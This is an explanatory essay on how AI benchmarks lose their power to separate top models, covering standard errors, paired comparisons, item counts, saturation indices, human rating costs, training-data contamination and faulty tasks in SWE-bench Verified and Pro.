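# When AI benchmarks can no longer tell the best models apart: detection, remedies and the cost of human evaluation

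## What it takes for a test to separate two models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores with new models, and companies and governments rely on them when choosing or regulating models. These decisions need a benchmark with discriminative power, meaning that its scores reliably show which of two models is better. Benchmarks tend to lose that power as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores no longer differ statistically and are near the highest score achievable in practice. The paper measures the degree of saturation with an index computed from leaderboard scores.

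MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) went from clearly separating models to no longer separating the best ones in about five years. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced this multiple-choice exam in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), with 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects taken from practice tests and other free material. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert level at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. DeepMind's Gopher reached 60% in December 2021 (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021), and DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.6% three months later (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). The gaps of 16 and 8 points were large enough to rank the three models without statistics.

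Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that the best models had reached or passed the human level on MMLU by 2025. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, scored about 1 point apart on that test. They scored 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor from 2024 with over 12,000 questions and ten options for each. By early 2026, however, the 15 best models on MMLU-Pro were within little more than 4 points of each other. On Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) leaderboard, dated 1 September 2026, the top three models score 92.38%, 91.59% and 91.50%, and the company has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated.

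### Standard error and confidence interval

An item is a single question, task or text in a test. Suppose that model A answers 95% of 500 items correctly and model B 94%. A leads by five items, and the lead might vanish if the makers of the test had picked 500 other items of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, therefore treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A model's score on the test is then an estimate of its score on the whole pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the two. For items marked right or wrong, with a share $p$ correct out of $n$, it is

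$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.97 points for A and 1.06 points for B. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, and intervals built this way contain the true score in 95 tests out of 100. A's interval is 93.1% to 96.9% and B's is 91.9% to 96.1%.

When two scores are measured separately, the squared standard error of their difference is the sum of their squared standard errors. The standard error of the one-point gap is therefore $\sqrt{0.97^2 + 1.06^2} = 1.44$ points, which gives a 95% margin of ±2.8 points, well above the one-point lead.

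### Comparing the models item by item

That calculation doesn't account for A and B having answered the same 500 items. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so comparing the models item by item cancels some of the chance variation that comes from which items are in the test. Statisticians call this a paired comparison.

Suppose A and B disagree on 6% of the items, or 30 of the 500. The other 470, which both got right or both got wrong, carry no information about which model is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of tests on long videos, points out in deriving the formula. For A to lead by one point, A alone must be right on 3.5% of the items and B alone on 2.5%. Now score each item +1 where only A is right, −1 where only B is right and 0 otherwise. If $d$ is the share of items on which the models disagree and $\delta$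 the gap, these values have a variance of $d - \delta^2$, here 0.0599. The standard error of the gap becomes

$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0599}{500}} \approx 1.09 \text{ points}$$

and the margin shrinks from 2.8 to 2.1 points. All of the gain comes from the overlap in the models' mistakes. Had their mistakes been unrelated, they would have disagreed on 10.4% of the items, and the margin would have stayed at 2.8.

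Pairing requires only keeping the item-level results, and it reduces the number of items a test needs. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons among five small open models on a public leaderboard. The paired method needed fewer items than the unpaired one in every comparison, by a median factor of 2.15.

### How many items a given gap requires

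Even the paired margin is twice the size of the gap between A and B. Researchers can plan a larger test by calculating its statistical power, the chance that a test of a given size detects a real difference. With 500 items, the power to detect this one-point gap is only about 15%, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%.

The number of items that 80% power requires follows from two conditions. Write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the item-level differences, so that the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A measured gap counts as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Measured gaps scatter around the true gap $\delta$, and for 80% of them to clear the threshold, $\delta$ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Together this means $\delta = 2.80\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and solving for $n$ gives

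$$n = \frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.0599$ and a gap of $\delta = 0.01$, the test needs about 4,700 items. This number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the items needed.

| True gap | Items needed if the models disagree on 6% of items | Items needed if they disagree on 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,170 | 580 |
| 1 point | 4,700 | 2,350 |
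| 0.5 points | 18,800 | 9,400 |
| 0.25 points | 75,300 | 37,700 |

In a similar example with a gap of 3 points and a variance of one ninth, Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions, and advises makers of new tests to write at least 1,000. That is sound advice for gaps of 3 points, but a test of 1,000 items would detect the one-point gap between A and B about one time in four.

The second column of figures matters because the inverse-square rule assumes that $\sigma$ stays constant as the gap shrinks. Two models that converge may also come to agree on more items, and then the number of items needed to separate them grows more slowly. Kotawala's figures for neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro show how much agreement can affect that number. The models in second and third place were 1.73 points apart and were right and wrong on nearly the same questions, so 778 items would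 have been enough to separate them. Fifth and sixth place were 1.88 points apart, but separating them would have taken 5,786 items because their mistakes overlapped far less.

Of the 40 leaderboard comparisons, all seven with gaps of 2 points or less failed the 80% standard, all with gaps above 5 points met it, and those in between were mixed. In the MMLU-Pro top ten, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours failed it, even though the test has 12,032 items. At scores around 92%, the unpaired margin on 12,000 questions is roughly 0.7 points. In the latest scores, from September 2026, the 0.79-point gap between first and second place is just above that margin, and the 0.09-point gap between second and third is far below it.

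All these figures treat the items as independent, and often they are not. Reading tests have several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for this grouping. Kotawala made a similar correction for subject areas in MMLU-Pro, and the number of neighbouring pairs of models that the test could not separate rose from 4 to 6 out of 9. Running each model several times on every item reduces the uncertainty, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but repetition cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 questions.

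### Why scores stop separating models

A test separates models only over a certain range of ability. In 2020, MMLU was too hard to separate three smaller versions of GPT-3, which scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, all at chance, although the largest had almost five times as many parameters as the smallest. Near the top of the range, scores have little room to differ. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% raises a model's score by 5 points, and an unpaired comparison needs about 430 items to detect that gain. Halving it from 2% to 1% is the same relative improvement, but it raises the score by only 1 point and takes about 2,300 items to detect.

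Some tests were too small from the start to separate the best systems. *PolyRoute* (2026), a twelve-language benchmark for systems that route requests, has 322 items in its main test set. Its five best systems disagree on 3.6% of these items on average, so the smallest gap the test can resolve at a strict significance level of 1% is 3.6 points. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, so *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language.

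Faulty items are harder to detect from scores alone. The answer key may be wrong, the options may not include a right answer, or the question may be too unclear to interpret with confidence. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports a manual review of 5,700 questions and estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty, with a rate of 57% in virology. Model rankings in several subjects changed on the corrected set. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) applied the same annotations to a slightly different pool of questions and found a rate of 6.25%, which confirms the arithmetic more than the judgments behind it. Such faults create a noise ceiling, a score above which gains reflect faults in the test rather than ability. If 6.5% of the items are faulty, a model that answers every sound item correctly scores 93.5% plus any points it gets by matching the key on the faulty ones. A lead of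 0.79 percentage points on a 12,000-question test is about 95 questions, while a fault rate of just 1% would mean 120 faulty questions.

Coarse scoring hides differences that the test items reveal. Right-or-wrong scoring gives a lucky guess the same credit as a sound derivation. Akhtar and colleagues note that averaging results into a single accuracy figure can also hide strengths and weaknesses in particular skills. Kotawala found, for instance, that specific subjects accounted for much of the 6.6-point gap between fourth and fifth place on MMLU-Pro. Two models with opposite strengths and weaknesses across subjects could get the same total score.

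Finally, a model's training data may have included the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for copies of 513 MMLU questions, found 13.8% of them contaminated, and estimates that exposure adds 3 to 5.4 points to accuracy, depending on the subject area. In a second experiment, six models' accuracy on 100 questions fell by an average of 7 points, and by almost 20 points in law, when the wording referred to things indirectly. Indirect wording may also make questions harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole loss. But even the lower estimate of 3 points from exposure is several times the gap between the leading models on MMLU-Pro. Contamination pushes scores towards the maximum and, where developers' training data differ, also produces gaps unrelated to ability.

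The test may also be sound, and the models may really be equally good at what it measures or have mastered it. A failure to find a difference does not establish this. In the example with 500 items, the paired interval for A's lead runs from −1.1 to +3.1 points. The data are equally compatible with no difference and with a lead of 2 points, which might matter a great deal to a buyer. Kotawala makes the same reservation about every unresolved pair, and *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* warns that finding no significant difference on 200 items establishes very little. To support a claim of equality, a tester has to decide beforehand the largest difference that would count as negligible, then run a test large enough for the whole interval to fit within that limit in either direction.

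### Human judgment and the ceiling of a rating scale

Many tasks, such as translation and speech synthesis, have no answer key, so a human rater has to judge the output. Raters can do this in three ways. They can give an absolute score, marking one output at a time on a fixed scale. They can give a pairwise preference, picking the better of two outputs for the same input. The result is a preference margin, which is how far the winner's share is from 50%. Or they can mark each error in an output and how serious it is, and the score is calculated from the tally.

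The mean opinion score, long the standard measure for synthetic speech, is an absolute score. Listeners rate recordings from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and a system's score is the average. In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) had 200 listeners rate 20 speech systems along with recordings of real people. The real speech averaged 3.70, so the practical ceiling of the scale was well below 5. The six best systems scored between 3.22 and 3.41, with margins of 0.13 to 0.16 on each score. If those are 95% margins, the margin on the difference between first and sixth place is about 0.21, which is larger than the 0.19 gap between them.

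The same listeners also compared each system directly with real speech, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). This separated some systems whose opinion scores were too close to tell apart. Vevo and TorToiSe, for example, had opinion scores of 3.36 and 3.22, but in the direct comparison Vevo scored +0.08, level with real speech, and TorToiSe scored −0.57, a difference about twice its margin of error. One pair picked from a table is weak evidence, but it agrees with published advice to reviewers of speech papers. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic naturalness test on isolated sentences as saturated, and recommends pairwise comparison and more difficult test sentences to reveal finer differences.

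Direct comparison with real speech also has a limit, because human recordings no longer mark the top of the quality scale once listeners prefer a system's speech to them. Listeners had done so in the published results for four of the 20 systems.

### What a comparison costs

For a test with an answer key, 4,700 items instead of 500 is mostly a matter of writing more questions and paying for more computing. With human raters the bill is

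cost = number of judgments × minutes per judgment × price per minute

Minixhofer and colleagues paid 200 listeners 10 dollars each for a session with a median length of 32 minutes, and collected 11,846 ratings. The ratings cost 2,000 dollars before any fees, or about 17 cents each. Based on the median session length, each rating took about half a minute, and listeners earned about 31 cents a minute.

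As systems converge, the number of judgments needed rises by the inverse-square rule, which applies to votes and ratings as well as exam questions. Each judgment also takes longer because small differences are harder to find. A listener replays the clip, and a reader comparing two competent reports has to check their figures, whereas a glance is enough when one report is plainly bad. The hourly rate rises when ordinary raters can no longer perceive the difference and the tester has to hire people who can. Suppose the gap between two speech systems halves, each judgment takes twice as long, and the work requires specialists at 60 dollars an hour. The number of ratings quadruples, and the bill of 2,000 dollars becomes about 51,000.

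Cooper and colleagues warn that mean opinion scores from separate listening tests are not comparable, because listeners judge each recording partly against the others they hear. Anyone who wants to compare a new system with last year's best therefore has to pay for ratings of both in the same test, even if the older system has been rated before.

The three factors also affect one another. A specialist's verdicts may vary less, which lowers $\sigma^2$ and the number of judgments needed. If the perceived gap $\delta$ is unchanged, a rater who costs three times as much per judgment saves money only if the variance falls below a third of what it was. If the specialist also perceives a larger gap, the savings grow because the number of judgments needed is inversely proportional to $\delta^2$. A rater who perceives twice the gap needs a quarter as many judgments at equal variance. Where lay raters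 perceive no difference, $\delta$ is zero for them and no number of their judgments will separate the two systems.

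## Measuring saturation across sixty benchmarks

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues combined the scores of the five best models on each of 60 text benchmarks into an index between 0 and 1. They also looked for properties that saturated benchmarks share. They counted 29 of the 60 as saturated, but that number depends heavily on one setting in the index's formula.

### Saturation and stagnation

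The paper calls a benchmark stagnated rather than saturated if its leading models are statistically alike but do not yet score near the practical ceiling. Stagnation can end when better models arrive. In slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, as a case where an architectural breakthrough ended a plateau. Noisy scoring or too few items can also make models look alike, and testers can fix these problems without waiting for better models.

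Akhtar and colleagues concede that stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart, because reliable estimates of a benchmark's noise and ceiling are rare. Their index does not separate the two, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. The leading model is then at the ceiling by definition, and only the gap between the leaders, relative to the noise, affects the result. LiveBench, a mixed test that its makers refresh regularly, has one of the highest index values in the study although its leaders score only about 79%, which the researchers describe as stagnation. Some of the 29 benchmarks in the headline count may therefore have stagnated rather than saturated.

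### How the index works

The index needs three numbers: the best score $s_1$, the fifth-best score $s_5$ and the number of items $n$. The first step replaces $n$ with a smaller effective test size, by default its square root. The second calculates the standard error of the gap between first and fifth place, using the unpaired formula from the previous section:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \sqrt{n}, \qquad SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

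The third step divides the gap by its standard error, and the last converts the ratio $R$ into the index $S$:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$S$ is 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models have equal scores, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. The paper labels values below 0.01 very low saturation, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or more very high. It counts a benchmark as saturated if $S$ is 0.7 or more.

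On a 500-item test where the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 76%, the effective size is 22.4 items, so the standard error of the gap is 12.4 points. The 4-point gap is 0.32 standard errors, and the index is $e^{-0.104}$, or about 0.90, which is very high saturation.

The labels don't match the usual significance test, which the paper also uses to decide whether the leaders are statistically alike. A gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors, the 95% threshold, has an index of about 0.02, which the paper calls low saturation. The index reaches 0.7 only when the gap is smaller than 0.6 standard errors. For gaps between 0.6 and 1.96 standard errors, the test finds no significant difference between first and fifth place, yet the label is only low or moderate. For example, the gap on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, is 11.4 points, or 1.23 standard errors. That is not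 significant by the paper's own criterion, but the paper says the benchmark has strong discriminative power.

The index also ignores the second, third and fourth scores, so a clear gap between first and fifth place is little help in judging whether first and second differ, which is often what a buyer wants to know. Leaderboards usually publish only total scores, so the formula can't use the paired comparison that would shrink the standard error. The formula also fails near the top of the scale, since it gives a model that scores 100% a standard error of zero.

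### How much depends on the test size

Akhtar and colleagues take the square root of the test size so that the index doesn't depend too strongly on how many items a benchmark has. In the example above, 500 items count as 22. With all 500, the same scores give a standard error of 2.6 points instead of 12.4, and the gap is 1.53 standard errors. The index then drops from 0.90 to about 0.10, which indicates low saturation.

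In general, using the full test size raises the default index to the power $\sqrt{n}$. With this rule, we can recalculate the index for the paper's five case studies, which are the two benchmarks already described, MATH-500 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index with square root of test size | Index with full test size |
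|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | below 0.0001 (very low) |

All five benchmarks change category. With the full test size, the gap between first and fifth place is significant on the last three but not on the first two.

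However, the order of the five stays the same, which suggests that the index is more reliable for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for judging whether either is saturated.

With the default index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks reach 0.7 and count as saturated. If the index used the full test size, at most 14 would. For any test with at least 12 items, reaching 0.7 at full size requires a default index above 0.9, and only 14 benchmarks reach 0.9.

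It is reasonable to discount the test size somewhat, because grouped items are not independent and because leaderboards differ in prompts and grading, a source of uncertainty that the formula for sampling error leaves out. But taking the square root reduces the test size much more than the known corrections do. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that grouped questions tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to cutting 9,622 questions to about 1,070, while the square root cuts them to 98. The true figure for a typical benchmark probably lies between the two versions of the index, and it could be estimated for each benchmark from repeated runs and item-level results.

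### Measuring spread and headroom separately

A second measure keeps saturation separate from stagnation. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores 158 benchmarks using results that developers reported for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Its discrimination score combines the share of model pairs whose gap exceeds 2% of the range of scores on that test with the spread of the middle 80% of scores. A separate score measures headroom, mainly as the distance between the models' average score and the maximum, with more weight on stronger models. A third measures how widely developers of capable models report results on the benchmark.

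The two technical scores often diverge, with a rank correlation of 0.46, and a single index would hide the difference. Tau2-bench Telecom, a customer-service test for AI agents, scores 0.90 for discrimination and 0.11 for headroom, so models are near the top on average but still spread out. ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles, scores 0.52 for discrimination and 0.87 for headroom, so models have plenty of room to improve but are less spread out.

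However, the 2% threshold does not depend on the number of items in a test. On a test where models span 20 points, a gap of 0.41 points would count as a real difference, although the unpaired margin on MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions is about 0.7 points. The score also compares all models, including weak ones, so it can be high on a test that no longer separates the leaders. HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, shows both problems. The data include HumanEval results for only four models, all six pairs cleared the threshold, and the benchmark got the highest possible value for that component. Yet Zhu and colleagues list it among benchmarks known to be saturated, and its low headroom score lowers it to 113th place overall.

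Their ranking changes little when they move the threshold between 0.5% and 5%, with rank correlations of at least 0.958. This is reason to trust the order, but it doesn't establish where to draw the line between saturated and unsaturated benchmarks.

### What the sixty benchmarks have in common

To choose the benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 model reports published between January 2022 and November 2025 by major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The reports mentioned 190 benchmarks. A benchmark from the reports had to appear in at least five of them, and the team also required public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and usable leaderboard data. The team found two more candidates by searching highly cited papers. They left out tests with images or audio, then added some benchmarks to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English.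 Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, and a second person reviewed every entry.

The sample therefore represents well-known text benchmarks, and the 48% share doesn't apply to benchmarks in general. It is also a snapshot, as the top five on MATH-500 include OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have long overtaken. EvalEval, a research coalition that includes some of the authors, publishes the code, leaderboard snapshots and annotations in *Benchmark Saturation*, so others can update the figures. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues propose a live index of saturation and name the quality of leaderboard data as the main obstacle.

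Older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated, but the trend isn't statistically significant. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% have an index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the average index rises from 0.51 to 0.60. The study divides 60 benchmarks into three age groups of about twenty each, so the difference amounts to two or three benchmarks. Frequently cited benchmarks also have higher index values, but that association is no longer significant after controlling for age.

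Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression model that included all the properties at once. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, and the model accounted for 88% of the variation in the index. That is a remarkably close fit, given that most of the properties show only weak associations individually. Part of the fit may be overfitting, because the model includes about ten properties and some interactions between them but only 60 benchmarks. Predicting the saturation of benchmarks left out of the fit would be a better test.

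Larger tests do separate models better, as the inverse-square rule implies, but the regression can't count as independent evidence of this because test size is part of the saturation index. If the top scores stay at 80% and 76%, the index is 0.90 with 500 items, 0.72 with 5,000 and 0.58 with 14,000. Saturation therefore falls from very high to moderate even though the models haven't changed.

Several features that benchmark makers might rely on showed no reliable effect on saturation. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with fixed options. The 14 that generate questions from templates didn't differ significantly from the other 46 (p = 0.10), although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. The 40 benchmarks with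 documented faults, such as wrong answers or contamination, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also older (51.5 months on average against 30.9). Faults may speed up saturation, or researchers may have had more time to find them in older benchmarks.

### Private test sets

Many benchmark makers keep test questions or answers private so that developers can't train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they reject the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. Their slides list private test sets under myths.

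The sample is too small for that conclusion. It contains 56 public benchmarks and 4 private ones (an earlier draft counted 8 as private). Suppose that none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, the best possible result for privacy. If someone drew four benchmarks at random from these 60, the chance that all four would be unsaturated is

$$\frac{31 \times 30 \times 29 \times 28}{60 \times 59 \times 58 \times 57} \approx 6.5\%$$

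Even if none of the four benchmarks had been saturated, a simple count of saturated and unsaturated benchmarks would not have shown a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Comparing the index values could be somewhat more sensitive, but four cases are too few to rule out a substantial protective effect.

It is plausible that keeping test questions private doesn't prevent saturation. Developers who know a test's format can practise on similar questions, and models that improve at the underlying skill will converge near the top even if no questions leak. Privacy mainly helps ensure that scores reflect skill rather than memorised answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, could reproduce complete test questions along with reference answers that were not in their input.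 Giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. If leaks help some models more than others, the resulting score gaps would lower the saturation index, as if the benchmark were better at telling models apart. A low index on a public benchmark is therefore no evidence that its ranking is sound.

Private tests also have to remain private in practice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports signs that AI agents recalled tests that were supposed to be hidden from them.

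### Does expert curation help?

Akhtar and colleagues state in their summary that expert-curated benchmarks resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones, whose questions come from large numbers of non-specialists. In the body of the paper, they conclude only that expert design may delay saturation. Crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average, and age differs significantly between types of curation (p = 0.0017). They report that expert-curated benchmarks are less saturated at comparable ages, but they don't name type of curation among the consistent effects in their regression, which also included age.

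Individual cases are also mixed. The paper cites ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as expert-curated benchmarks that have stayed unsaturated for years. But BIG-Bench Hard is a selection from BIG-Bench, which the paper elsewhere describes as crowdsourced, so the distinction between the two types is unclear. The appendix illustrates its annotations with two expert-curated benchmarks, and both are saturated by the default index. MATH-500 has an index of 0.92, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has an index of about 0.80 when calculated from the scores and test size in the appendix.

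Experts may help by writing harder questions, which give models more room to differ, and by making fewer mistakes, which raises the noise ceiling. The 60 benchmarks can't isolate the effect of expertise because they don't include expert and crowdsourced question sets matched in age, difficulty and number of questions.

### Mastery or a worn-out test

Akhtar and colleagues argue that if a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined skill, scores that converge near its ceiling may mean that models have mastered the skill. If scores converge because the test is too noisy or too shallow, however, the models may still differ in ways that matter to users. Faulty tasks can also make scores plateau, as they did on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. According to the slides, saturation on a benchmark with known faults is the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about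 a model's capabilities is settled.

One way to check for mastery is to repair the test and see whether the scores hold. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, did this with CORE-Bench Hard, whose 45 tasks require an AI agent to get a published paper's code running and answer questions about the output. After one agent came close to the maximum score, they searched the top agents' logs for faults in the tasks. They found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong answer keys, and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file of old results. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, the best agent solved all 39 and several others missed only one, so the high scores had not come from the shortcuts alone.

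Nadgir and colleagues also tested agents on 19 tasks, mostly from other fields, including physics and engineering. Twelve agents scored between 84.2% and 100%, and the top five didn't differ significantly. They conclude that saturation extends to new fields. The high scores support the claim that the skill transfers, but the lack of a significant difference adds little evidence. With 19 tasks, the 95% interval for a perfect score starts at 83.2%, so the test could detect only large differences between agents.

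### When to retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide at the design stage how they will revise, expand or retire a test, and to act on that plan once the leading systems become statistically indistinguishable. Until then, makers should add more or harder items, report results by subskill, refresh the content, and publish confidence intervals and the spread of top scores alongside the best result.

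Refreshing a benchmark may not be enough alone to prevent saturation. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both receive new questions, and both exceed 0.7 on the default index. New questions of the same difficulty and number reduce the risk of leaks but don't make the test better at detecting small differences between models.

The paper sets no numerical threshold for retiring benchmarks, and its index would be a poor basis for one. A rule to retire benchmarks at 0.9 would remove the 500-item test with top scores of 80% and 76% if the index is calculated with the default setting but keep it if the full test size is used. A more stable rule would be to retire a benchmark once the whole confidence interval for the gap between the leading models lies within the range its users consider negligible. If the interval is too wide for that, the test needs more items before anyone can decide.

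A saturated test can still serve another purpose. Zhu and colleagues would demote such tests to basic checks, which a new model should pass but which no longer count towards a ranking. Nadgir and colleagues object more broadly to replacing a benchmark as soon as accuracy levels off, because it may still separate systems in other respects. The corrected CORE-Bench could no longer rank the best agents by accuracy, but it still revealed a large difference between scaffolds, the software through which a model uses tools and runs commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks with one scaffold and 51.3% with another.

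Repeated runs also showed that the agents' confidence was unreliable, which accuracy figures don't measure. Five agents, each tested five more times, succeeded in 93% of attempts but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. No agent's confidence distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

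## SWE-bench: a plateau caused by faulty tasks

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a public code repository in which someone reported a problem and a developer later fixed it. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a code change, or patch. It never sees the tests that grade the patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once a patch solves the problem. Others already pass and should keep passing, to check that the patch broke nothing else. A patch that passes every test solves the task, and any other patch scores zero.

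The tests come from the original fix and check for that particular solution, so another solution that works just as well may fail them.

The first version of SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with tasks from 12 Python repositories. To remove unfair tasks, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, for a total of about 5,100 reviews. It published the best 500 tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and developers soon reported scores on it for most major models.

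### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82).

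In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that the description doesn't specify. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working patch that uses a different name fails with an import error. In a further 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't ask for. A task from the mathematics library sympy describes one bug, but its tests come from a fix for three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

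The auditors chose tasks that were hard for a strong model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated earlier, relying partly on the three-person review. If no model could solve any of the 82, the noise ceiling would be 83.6%, less than 3 percentage points above the best score at the time.

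GPT-5.2 did, however, solve 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled which release of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, varying its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identifier.

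These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many points this added to their scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, looked for an indirect sign of memorisation and found no significant link between a task's age and how often the ten best systems solve it. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because even the newest tasks are older than the leading models.

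OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. The same questioning had produced fewer and milder signs of memorisation on Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to Pro, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

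The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task description includes a list of requirements, which should prevent problems like the unmentioned function name. The share of tasks solved by the best models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two reviews. In the first, AI agents ran the tests, searched the repository and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis.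 They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

Most of the faults were of four kinds:

- Overly strict tests insist on implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify, and reject patches that work.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete patches pass.
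- Misleading prompts contradict the tests or point towards the wrong behaviour.

The engineers agreed with the agents' choice of category in 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Such faults are easy to miss because nobody has a reason to investigate a patch that passes its tests.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation five months after making it. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower, because the engineers saw only suspect tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault.

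Scale AI's repairs broadly support the estimate. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report repairing or removing 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks (66%). About half of these had faults in the grading software or the computing environment, which OpenAI's four categories don't cover. In 190 tasks (26% of the total), the main fault was an unstated requirement, a contradiction between description and tests, or insufficient tests. That is close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent-assisted review.

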